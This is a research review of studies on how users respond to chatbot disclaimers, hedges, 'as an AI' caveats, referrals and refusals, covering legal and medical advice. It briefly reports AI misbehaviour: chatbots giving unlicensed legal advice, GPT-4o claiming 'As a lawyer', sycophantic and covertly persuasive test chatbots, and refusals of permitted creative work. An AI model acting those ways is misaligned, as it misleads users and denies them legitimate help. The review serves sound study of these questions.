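American law limits who may give legal advice, which is the background to legal disclaimers. Anyone may give general legal information, such as how long tenants usually have to respond to an eviction notice, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation, such as by telling a tenant which defence to use. If anyone else does this, courts call it the unauthorised practice of law.

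*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots give legal advice, using conversations based on 65 court cases about unlicensed advice. Each conversation began with the client's problem, followed by three successive requests for the kind of help that the court had ruled only a lawyer could give. Across 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, 58.4% of the answers contained legal advice, and newer models gave significantly more of it.

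The change in tone shows in how models answered someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) began with a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and offered general information. GPT-5.5 (2026) assumed the user was in California and said the employer might well treat the outburst as an immediate resignation.

Referrals remain common in law, as in medicine. The models recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81% of their answers, or 61.5% excluding weak suggestions such as "consider having a lawyer review these documents". The rate was lower for newer models, but this trend was not statistically significant. It also fell within conversations, typically by about 13 percentage points between the first answer and the second. A user may therefore see the advice to consult a lawyer at the start of a conversation but not when the chatbot drafts the court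 papers.

Four lawyers who reviewed some of the conversations worried that ready-made advice and documents would discourage people from talking to an expert. One was worried by how certain a chatbot's step-by-step instructions sounded, because a user who went ahead alone would probably fail. This is an informed prediction, but no users took part in the study. Escher and colleagues recommend testing whether the encouragement and lists of resources in chatbot answers lead people to hire a lawyer.

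In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), 20 legal experts discussed how a chatbot should respond to realistic questions from the public. They could write their own response or choose from seven strategies, which ranged from a warning or a refusal to recommending a course of action. They generally favoured giving relevant information over giving a legal judgement, and their preferences didn't centre on disclaimers. Some suggested using follow-up questions to draw out the facts and help users work out what they needed to ask. Unlike a disclaimer, these questions would show users which facts matter, which would help them judge whether the answer fits their case. The workshops recorded what experts thought suitable and didn't test how the public would react.

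Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed members of the UK public answers to 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, half written by lawyers and half by GPT-4o. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, with 100 people, those who didn't know who had written the answers gave GPT-4o's an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller difference in the same direction.

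Participants who knew which answers came from a language model rated them about the same as the lawyers' answers (7.42 and 7.30, not a significant difference). This is the closest the study comes to testing a disclaimer, because the label showed participants that no lawyer had written the advice. They were not told that the advice might be wrong or that they should check it.

Three of the chatbot's 18 answers began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor", the opposite of a disclaimer. Schneiders and colleagues kept these phrases in their first two experiments and removed them for the third, in which 110 people guessed the source of the answers better than chance. The claim to be a lawyer may have slightly raised confidence in those answers. Several answers from both sources also recommended seeing a solicitor, and the researchers did not vary this advice.

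The study didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers were as good as the lawyers', but one of its examples shows the danger of high confidence if they aren't. A user asked about a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o based its answer on that name. The lawyer worked out that the user probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section prohibits. A reader without legal training could easily find GPT-4o's answer just as convincing.

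None of these three legal studies compares the same advice with and without a disclaimer, so they can't show how "I am not a lawyer" affects trust or behaviour. An experiment could adapt Schneiders and colleagues' materials to include both sound and flawed advice, and randomly add nothing, a general disclaimer or a specific warning, such as "this depends on whether your lease allows changes by word of mouth". Participants could then choose to act on the advice or spend part of their payment on a lawyer's opinion, which would reveal more than a confidence rating.

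### Why might a disclaimer have so little effect?

The simplest explanation is that people don't notice the warning. In the German experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. But when the researchers excluded these people, the rest still showed no clear response to the warning. This suggests that inattention isn't the whole explanation, although the second analysis included fewer than half of the participants and could have missed a modest effect.

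People may also stop responding to a warning they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. This is plausible for chatbots, whose disclaimers often use the same few phrases whatever the question. Nahar and colleagues found that giving reasons for refusing helped less when refusals were frequent, which might have a similar cause. The disclaimer experiments described here can't demonstrate habituation, because they did not track whether people's responses weakened over repeated exposures.

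Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, infers habituation to disclaimers from a single survey of 52 people, in which a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to its influence on them. This is weak evidence, particularly because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

Ignoring a repeated disclaimer can be reasonable if it appears as often on good answers as on bad ones. The odds that an answer is wrong, once you have seen the disclaimer, are

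odds after = odds before × (*w* / *r*)

where *w* is the share of wrong answers that carry a disclaimer and *r* is the share of right answers that do. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, so the odds are 1 to 4. If 90% of both wrong and right answers carry the disclaimer, the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the disclaimer has told you nothing about this answer. If it appears on 90% of wrong answers and only 30% of right ones, the odds rise to 3 to 4, a 43% chance that the answer is wrong.

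These figures are invented, but some evidence suggests that real disclaimers can be uninformative in this way. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so looking out for disclaimers would not have helped a user avoid the harmful answers.

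Referrals can be more informative than disclaimers, at least about the symptoms. All four models that Reis tested gave more explicit or urgent referrals when the patient's problem was more urgent. A referral such as "Go to the emergency department now" also gives people something to do, whereas people who read "this is not medical advice" must decide for themselves what to do. Referrals could therefore be more effective than disclaimers, although these studies did not compare the two.

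A third possibility is that users think a disclaimer is there to protect the company legally, not to inform them. Texas law gives this suspicion some basis. In 1999 a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and other documents, was practising law. As Escher and colleagues recount, the Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer, so a disclaimer there can help the company legally even if it does nothing for the user.

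This shows why a company might want a disclaimer, but not how users interpret it. None of the studies here asked people who they thought the warning was for. The answer would be useful because someone who sees a disclaimer as legal boilerplate might dismiss it even after reading it carefully.

Companies also have a reason to leave disclaimers out. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI and who suggests that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. This is his opinion, not a finding about users, and it fits poorly with the German experiment. If adding a general disclaimer barely lowers trust, removing one shouldn't raise it much. Both could still be true if "I'm not a doctor" worries people more than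 a warning about data sources, or if small differences in trust add up over many conversations.

Finally, a disclaimer could increase the trust it was supposed to restrain, because some people may read it as a sign of honesty and see a chatbot that admits its limits as more reliable. One of Todkar's participants wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which raised their confidence in the information.

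The third experiment in *Always Check Important Information!* provides stronger evidence. Readers found a text more credible if it came with a disclaimer explaining the AI's limitations. A notice explaining the AI's strengths also raised credibility, which admitting a weakness can't explain. Perhaps readers appreciated any explanation of how the system works, or took the extra information as a sign of care.

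A disclaimer could also make some users suspicious and reassure others, leaving average trust unchanged. The German experiment can't rule this out because it compared separate groups of people. A first check would be to compare the spread of ratings in the two groups, since ratings would probably vary more among those who saw the disclaimer if it pushed people in opposite directions.

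## How do users react to "as an AI" caveats and hedged answers?

A sentence such as "As an AI, I'm not sure, so I can't answer that" combines a disclosure that the speaker is an AI, an admission of uncertainty and a refusal. A user might find the disclosure pointless, the admission helpful and the refusal annoying.

### Three parts of one sentence

Suppose a user asks whether tomato plants can harm a dog. An experiment could change one part of the reply at a time:

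| What changes | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Tomato leaves can make dogs ill." |
| The speaker's identity | "As an AI, I can tell you that tomato leaves can make dogs ill." |
| The expressed certainty | "I'm not sure, but I think tomato leaves can make dogs ill." |
| Whether there is an answer | "I can't answer that." |

Comparing each of the other replies with the plain answer would show what each part does alone. Researchers could also combine the parts to see whether one changes the effect of another. For replies that give an answer, let *A* be 1 if the reply contains "as an AI" and *H* be 1 if it contains a hedge:

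rating = *a* + *bA* + *cH* + *d*(*A* × *H*)

If *b* is zero and *d* is negative, users don't mind "as an AI" in a confident answer, but the phrase makes them like a hedged answer less. They might take the phrase to mean that the system could never be sure.

Chatbots often use "as an AI" to introduce a specific limit, as in "As an AI, I can't examine your dog", which tells the user more than "I'm an AI" does. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists edits that make chatbot text less human-like. One adds a disclosure that the system is an AI, and another replaces a claim to have voted with the statement that AI systems cannot vote. Users may well react differently to a general disclosure than to a stated limit.

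None of the studies described here tests the effect of the phrase "as an AI" by itself in a chatbot's replies. Wester and colleagues put the phrase in the title of their paper on refusals, but they compared styles of refusal rather than replies with and without it. The closest evidence comes from experiments with labels and banners placed around the chat.

### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

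Some laws now require such reminders. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. A California law quoted in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) requires companion chatbots to show periodic notices that they are "artificially generated and not human".

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label of this kind in the week before the European rule took effect. They asked 1,500 UK adults to chat with an AI that argued for a policy, and measured their support for it from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

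Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers' test ruled out a difference larger than 3.7 points, and they had decided in advance to treat anything smaller as unimportant. The label also made practically no difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation. In the group that read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

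The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The chatbot's instructions, by contrast, were new to them. A reminder might therefore matter more where people could mistake the AI for a person, such as on a telephone helpline.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found much the same in more personal conversations. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. For some, a banner above the chat read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on trust, on feeling understood and cared for, or on willingness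 to use the chatbot again. All the differences in how people saw the chatbot were smaller than 0.08 standard deviations.

Two other groups saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For one of these groups, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being. The warnings lowered trust and willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they didn't clearly change how far people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because for the shorter warning the data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.19 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter.

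An "as an AI" caveat might have a stronger effect than a banner because it interrupts the conversation and comes from the chatbot itself. In an opinion paper covered in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could deepen the distress of someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness. They expect less harm in less emotional conversations and call for research to test their argument. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain banner didn't make people feel less cared for, but their participants had a single short chat with an unfamiliar system, which is very different from months with a companion chatbot.

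Some evidence suggests that people respond to how a chatbot presents itself even when they know what it is. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people revealed modestly more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, although they knew it wasn't. An "as an AI" caveat could make users more guarded without telling them anything new.

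### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges more directly in an early large experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources, including web searches. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

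One group saw these answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
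|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

For the group without AI, agreement is the share of answers that happened to match the AI's. Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges made a significant difference on all four measures and impersonal hedges on none. Kim and colleagues conclude that a hedge's perspective matters, but the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in willingness to use the system. The evidence that "I'm not sure" improves accuracy more than "It's not clear" is therefore weak.

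People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. For people who saw first-person hedges, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't significant. In these within-group comparisons, impersonal wording seems to have reduced agreement at least as much as first-person wording.

This may be because first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including the answers it didn't hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. Refusals had no such effect in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

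When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This difference might explain why only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. A few participants across the two groups thought the system hedged to avoid liability or because of restrictions on medical advice, which would be reasons to treat a hedge like a legal disclaimer.

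Random hedges could improve accuracy here only because the AI was wrong so often and people could look elsewhere. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of people who searched the web themselves from 23.0% to 34.1%. It lowered their accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the expected change in accuracy from hedging an answer is

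8.4(1 − *q*) − 3.0*q* = 8.4 − 11.4*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the corresponding changes were −11.7 and +15.2 points, and the threshold is about 0.57. If an AI is right 90% of the time, hedging at random would lower people's accuracy by about 2 points with the first-person wording and 9 with the impersonal one. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and they leave out any effect on the answers without hedges. They suggest that a more accurate chatbot wouldn't produce the gain Kim and colleagues found unless it hedged mainly when it was wrong.

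### What models know and what people think they know

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers give some indication of which are likely to be right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant estimated the probability that the model was right on each of 40 questions.

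When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling which answers were wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second set of experiments, the models wrote explanations saying that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence rose with each step, and also with the length of the reply. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while replies with no explanation were about nine. Longer explanations didn't make people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Following "I'm not sure" with several detailed paragraphs may therefore weaken the warning.

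Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. But participants saw matched and mismatched wording mixed together. Someone who used a chatbot with reliable hedges for weeks might learn to pay more attention to them.

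Matching the wording to the model's probability helped participants judge the model, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search the web when a hedge made them doubt the AI. A hedge may be of little help to a user who has no other source.

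Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. The share of people who relied on the answer was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

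Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with about 73% of the answers that began by expressing doubt in the first person. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who checked a hedged answer and found it was right counted as agreeing with the AI, even if they hadn't relied on it.

### Putting hedges in the right places

Current models' hedges do carry some information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. By the odds formula used above for disclaimers, seeing a hedge multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by

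24.7 / 11.1 ≈ 2.2

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were also wrong 40.2% of the time. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors. Many of the test questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place the question was about. About 94% of the models' answers to these questions didn't mention the missing information.

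*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how people react when an AI hedges in the right or wrong places. The 210 UK participants read recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picked one out and placed it. In most versions, participants couldn't see the piece. Taking the person's role, they said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to check. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages.

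| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges where the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Describing the chosen piece made it much easier to tell them apart, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong moves helped further and had little downside. But the researchers could place the hedges this well only because they knew the correct piece, which a chatbot in real use wouldn't know.

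The last row shows a more realistic test, in which the researchers added a hedge whenever GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were spread over many pieces. On the moves in this study, those probabilities were no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so both right and wrong moves got hedges. People heeded the hedges and made worse decisions, accepting 18.5 points fewer right moves and only 6.9 points fewer wrong ones than with the description alone.

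The game was difficult, with only 36% of these moves correct, and participants judged recordings instead of playing. A model that detected its own errors more reliably would also produce better hedges. But the experiment makes it hard to defend hedging everything just to be safe. The precise description can help even when the AI doesn't detect its mistake. In the tomato example, "I'm assuming you mean the leaves, not ripe fruit" would let the user catch a misunderstanding even if the chatbot had detected no reason to hedge.

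An AI can also ask what the user means. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the game with newer models, GPT-5 asked for clarification after 16.7% of instructions and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. Each model hedged less than 1% of the time.

### Do people like hedged answers less?

A hedge could improve people's decisions and still make them enjoy the chatbot less. Kim and colleagues found roughly this with first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by 8.9 points but lowered willingness to use the system by about a third of a point, though they didn't measure satisfaction itself. The conflict isn't inevitable. With impersonal hedges, accuracy and willingness to use were both slightly higher than with no hedge, although neither difference was significant.

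More confidence doesn't always please people either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people played a word game with advice from GPT. The players were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice containing either hedges or boosters (words that stress certainty, such as "definitely").

The averages may hide disagreement about what a chatbot's doubt means. In a student thesis at Aalborg University with only 24 participants, people generally rated confident answers as more credible, but some lost trust when the chatbot was too assertive, and some found it more honest when it admitted doubt. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured personality traits that might predict these differences. Kim and colleagues showed each person in the hedged groups four hedged and four plain answers, so their data could give a first idea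 of how much the effect varies between people. In the impersonal group, people differed so much in their use of the linked sources that the statistical model of source use didn't fit properly.

People who distrust a chatbot's answers may still keep talking to it. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), whose English title begins *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression*, reports an experiment in which 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. When the model expressed a lot of uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less and saw more risk and less benefit in the topic, but they also had longer conversations with more turns. The paper's explanation is that they were more motivated to seek information. They may equally have kept asking because they hadn't yet got a clear answer, and the length of a conversation doesn't show whether they ended it better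 informed.

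## Do experts and novices react differently?

A pharmacist and a customer might ask a chatbot the same question about ibuprofen and get the same hedged answer. The pharmacist can compare it with what she already knows, while the customer has little else to go on. They might well react differently, but few studies are relevant, and those that are use "expertise" to mean different things.

### Three kinds of expertise

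Subject knowledge means knowing about the topic of the question, as a pharmacist knows about painkillers. Experience with AI means having used chatbots a lot or understanding how they work. General literacy is broader than knowledge of one subject. Health literacy, for example, is the ability to find, understand and use information to make decisions about health. These don't always go together. The pharmacist may never have used a chatbot, and a programmer who can explain why language models hallucinate may know nothing about painkillers.

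People who know the subject may find a caveat redundant because they can judge the answer themselves. In *Wrong with Confidence*, seeing a hedge multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by about 2.2. At that rate, a customer who assumes that 20% of answers are wrong should raise that estimate to about 35% after seeing a hedge. A pharmacist who recognises the answer as standard advice and puts the chance of an error at 2% should raise it only to about 4%.

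But a caveat about a specific problem may be more useful to the pharmacist than to the customer. If the chatbot warns, "This may not be safe with reduced kidney function," she knows what to check, whereas the customer may have no idea how well their kidneys work. She loses little from a refusal because she has reference books, but it could seem absurd to her because she knows the information is routine.

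Experienced chatbot users may not need reminding that chatbots make mistakes. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) quotes a participant who said of a chatbot, "I did not trust it 100%, because you should never do that." Yet someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts may take a hedge more seriously than a newcomer would. Experience also teaches people how to rephrase a refused request, so a refusal may hinder them less, or it may annoy them more because they know of another chatbot that would have answered.

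People with low health literacy may have the most to gain from a medical warning but also the most trouble interpreting it. Those with high health literacy may understand the warning but have already planned to check the answer. In their survey, Denecke and Gabarron found no significant association between trust in the answers and either self-rated health literacy or earlier use of chatbots for medical advice.

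### Complaints from people who know more or less about AI

For *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), Kim, Lee and colleagues reviewed 59 papers and sorted the problems described there into seven categories. They then asked 107 people, recruited through Prolific, to submit ChatGPT conversations from the last 30 days in which a reply had dissatisfied them. (This is a different team from Kim, Liao and colleagues, who tested hedges.)

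For each of these replies, participants chose one or more categories of complaint and rated their dissatisfaction with each from 1 to 10. They also explained what was wrong and pointed out any later message in which they had tried to fix it. The researchers removed conversations that participants barely remembered or had held for fun or as a test, and conversations with models other than GPT-3.5. This left 522 complaints from 94 people about 377 replies.

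Participants had also rated their knowledge of how large language models work on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers compared those who chose 1 to 3 with those who chose 5 to 7. The last two columns of the table show each group's complaints by category.

| Complaint | Number | Average severity | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | 168 | 5.56 | 29.6% | 31.6% |
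| Too general, unoriginal or thin | 107 | 5.09 | 27.0% | 17.7% |
| Poor format, length or tone | 106 | 6.14 | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 83 | 6.52 | 11.8% | 17.4% |
| Refused to answer | 27 | 6.37 | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 27 | 4.81 | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Unethical or biased | 4 | 6.25 | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Refusals made up only 5% of the complaints but had the second-highest average severity, after inaccuracy. This ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 27 refusal complaints. The only significant difference Kim and colleagues report between two categories is that inaccurate replies bothered people more than general or unoriginal ones.

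The refusal category covered replies like "As a language model, I am not capable", which ChatGPT gave when someone asked for its opinion, raised a controversial issue or wanted recent information. The category therefore combines policy refusals, knowledge refusals and AI caveats. Chatbots that can search the web now have less reason to refuse questions about recent events.

Complaints about general or unoriginal answers were four times as common as complaints about refusals, but milder. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that people mind partial compliance less than an outright refusal. But the first group also includes complaints about answers that were merely dull, and GPT-3.5 may often have given vague answers without withholding anything.

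Users who knew less about language models complained about refusals more often, but those who complained were about equally dissatisfied in both groups, with an average severity of 6.92 for low-knowledge users and 6.82 for high-knowledge users. Severity is more relevant than frequency to whether expertise changes the reaction, but the comparison includes only 13 complaints from one group and 11 from the other. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about two points in either direction, so the similar averages don't show that the groups react alike.

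The difference in frequency is hard to interpret because it depends on both how often users meet refusals and how often they mind them. If a chatbot refuses in a share *r* of conversations and the user minds a refusal with probability *m*, the share of conversations that lead to a complaint about a refusal is

*r* × *m*

Complaint rates alone don't show whether novices and experts react differently to refusals. Suppose, hypothetically, that novices complain about refusals in 4% of conversations and experts in 2%. Novices might meet refusals in 8% of conversations and experts in 4%, with both groups complaining about half of them. Or both groups might meet refusals in 6% of conversations, with novices complaining about two thirds of them and experts about one third.

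Kim and colleagues suggest that low-knowledge users asked for more things that ChatGPT couldn't do. That is plausible, but their study can't confirm it, because they collected only replies that users found dissatisfying. Users who thought a refusal was reasonable had no reason to submit it.

The evidence that the groups differ in how often they complain about refusals is also fairly weak. The researchers' significance test covered all seven categories together and treated each complaint as independent, although many users submitted several. In their abstract, they also say that low-knowledge users had more complaints about accuracy, but their results show the reverse.

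Users often gave up on the problem or ended the conversation after a refusal. Across all kinds of complaint, low-knowledge users were more likely to give up or repeat the same request, and they solved slightly fewer of their problems. Kim and colleagues therefore propose telling these users more directly what the chatbot can't do. They didn't test this, but it could help someone who doesn't know whether rephrasing a request is worth trying.

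### Skill, experience and literacy in experiments

Experiments can show whether expertise changes people's reactions to the same message, but the three described here tested messages quite unlike refusals or disclaimers.

In one part of *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), an AI assistant either did or didn't announce its advanced abilities. The announcement raised novices' trust from 3.50 to 4.45 on a five-point scale and lowered experts' trust from 2.05 to 1.35. Experts called the statements "repetitive" or "unnecessary". This might suggest that experts find caveats redundant, though the statements described the assistant's abilities rather than its limits.

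However, Google's Gemini played these novices and experts, so their comments show how a language model portrays an expert, which may be only a stereotype. Only 32 real people took part, and they played the strategy game StarCraft II instead of using an assistant. Some learned that their AI opponent was superhuman.

| Skill of real players | Trust without disclosure | Trust with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
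| Novice | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Intermediate | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Expert | 3.25 | 4.60 |

Novices and experts trusted the AI more when they knew how strong it was, while intermediate players trusted it less. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the 32 players were split across three conditions and three skill levels, leaving fewer than four people per group on average. The simulations also mispredicted how fair people would find the game. Simulated players thought it was fairer when they knew the AI was superhuman, but real players at every skill level thought it was less fair. Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about disclaimers, because players learned about an opponent's strengths rather than a helper's limits.

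The largest of the three experiments concerned experience with AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults three conversations in which someone asked for health advice: whether to eat eggs when trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs to preserve fertility. Each participant was told that the adviser in all three conversations was a human nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Afterwards, participants rated the adviser's competence and benevolence, and reported how much they had used generative AI.

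People with more AI experience gave the advisers higher ratings. Landrum and colleagues conclude that this was true regardless of who gave the advice, because experience didn't significantly change the differences between advisers. But their regression allows a closer look. The coefficient for experience was 0.11 for the AI nurse's competence. Adding the adjustments for the other advisers gives

ChatGPT: 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17

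human nurse: 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01

These figures are the change in perceived competence, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of experience. Experienced users may think more highly of AI advisers in particular, though the adjustments could be due to chance. For benevolence, the three figures were much closer together, at 0.07 to 0.11.

Medical scepticism had a clearer effect. The researchers measured it with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agreed more with these statements rated the AI nurse as more competent, but not the human nurse or ChatGPT. The correlation for the AI nurse was only 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in its ratings. Still, this is a reason to distinguish knowledge from confidence in one's own knowledge. A sceptic who feels like an expert might dismiss "ask your doctor" for a different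 reason from a doctor who doesn't need the advice.

No adviser in this experiment refused a request, and the researchers didn't add disclaimers to the answers. The nearest thing to a disclaimer was the description of ChatGPT as a general-purpose system not designed for clinical use. People found ChatGPT's advice about as credible as the AI nurse's (3.21 and 3.13 out of 5). But the two advisers also differed in name and familiarity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of admitting a limit.

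In the same experiment, participants gave lower credibility ratings to accurate advice that went against common expectations, such as advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Ratings were 0.48 points lower for such advice about chest discomfort and 0.20 points lower for diet. Hedging this kind of advice could therefore make a novice reject a correct answer they already doubted, but have little effect on a doctor, who might recognise the advice as sound.

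Degachi and colleagues tested health literacy with 57 people, who read a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot wrote in either a friendly style, with emojis and humour, or a scientific one, with statistics and technical terms. The chatbot made one factual error in each conversation, and participants could open links to accurate sources before answering three questions.

Two thirds of the participants opened no links. People with low health literacy clicked on fewer links than those with high literacy when using the friendly chatbot, but on more when using the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low literacy may have struggled with the scientific answers and looked for help in the sources. People with low literacy also saw the scientific chatbot as riskier than the friendly one, whereas those with medium or high literacy saw it as less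 risky.

These patterns need to be tested with more people. The researchers used a statistical model that estimated 18 quantities from 57 people. For counts such as visits to a source page, they also assumed that the variance would roughly equal the average after accounting for the other factors. The average was 3.56 visits, but the variance was 7.65² ≈ 58, because four people opened the pages more than 20 times each. A few very active users could therefore have made chance differences look significant.

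Health literacy didn't significantly change how the chatbot's style affected people's accuracy, their satisfaction or how often they agreed with it. The chatbot gave no refusals or disclaimers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about them. If people with low health literacy do check more when an answer is hard to understand, a technical warning might prompt some of them to check and leave others confused.

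### Refusals at work

Professionals may resent a refusal because it takes over a decision they consider part of their job. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who had used language models for their writing were frustrated that they couldn't get help with sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One explained that part of writing comedy is noticing that a draft is offensive and making it more acceptable, and that AI models were starting to do this before the writer had "a chance to explore".

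This complaint may depend on expertise. Comedians are used to rejecting bad jokes and may see no need for the model to do it first. Someone with less practice might welcome the help, but the study did not compare comedians with amateurs.

Qin and colleagues' experiment with 22 creative writers can't show whether experts and novices react differently, because the researchers accepted anyone who identified as a creative writer and didn't classify them by expertise. In an earlier round with eight other writers, one said a refusal would be more acceptable with "a reasonable reason". Some thought a question about their motives would make a refusal gentler or help them reflect on their approach.

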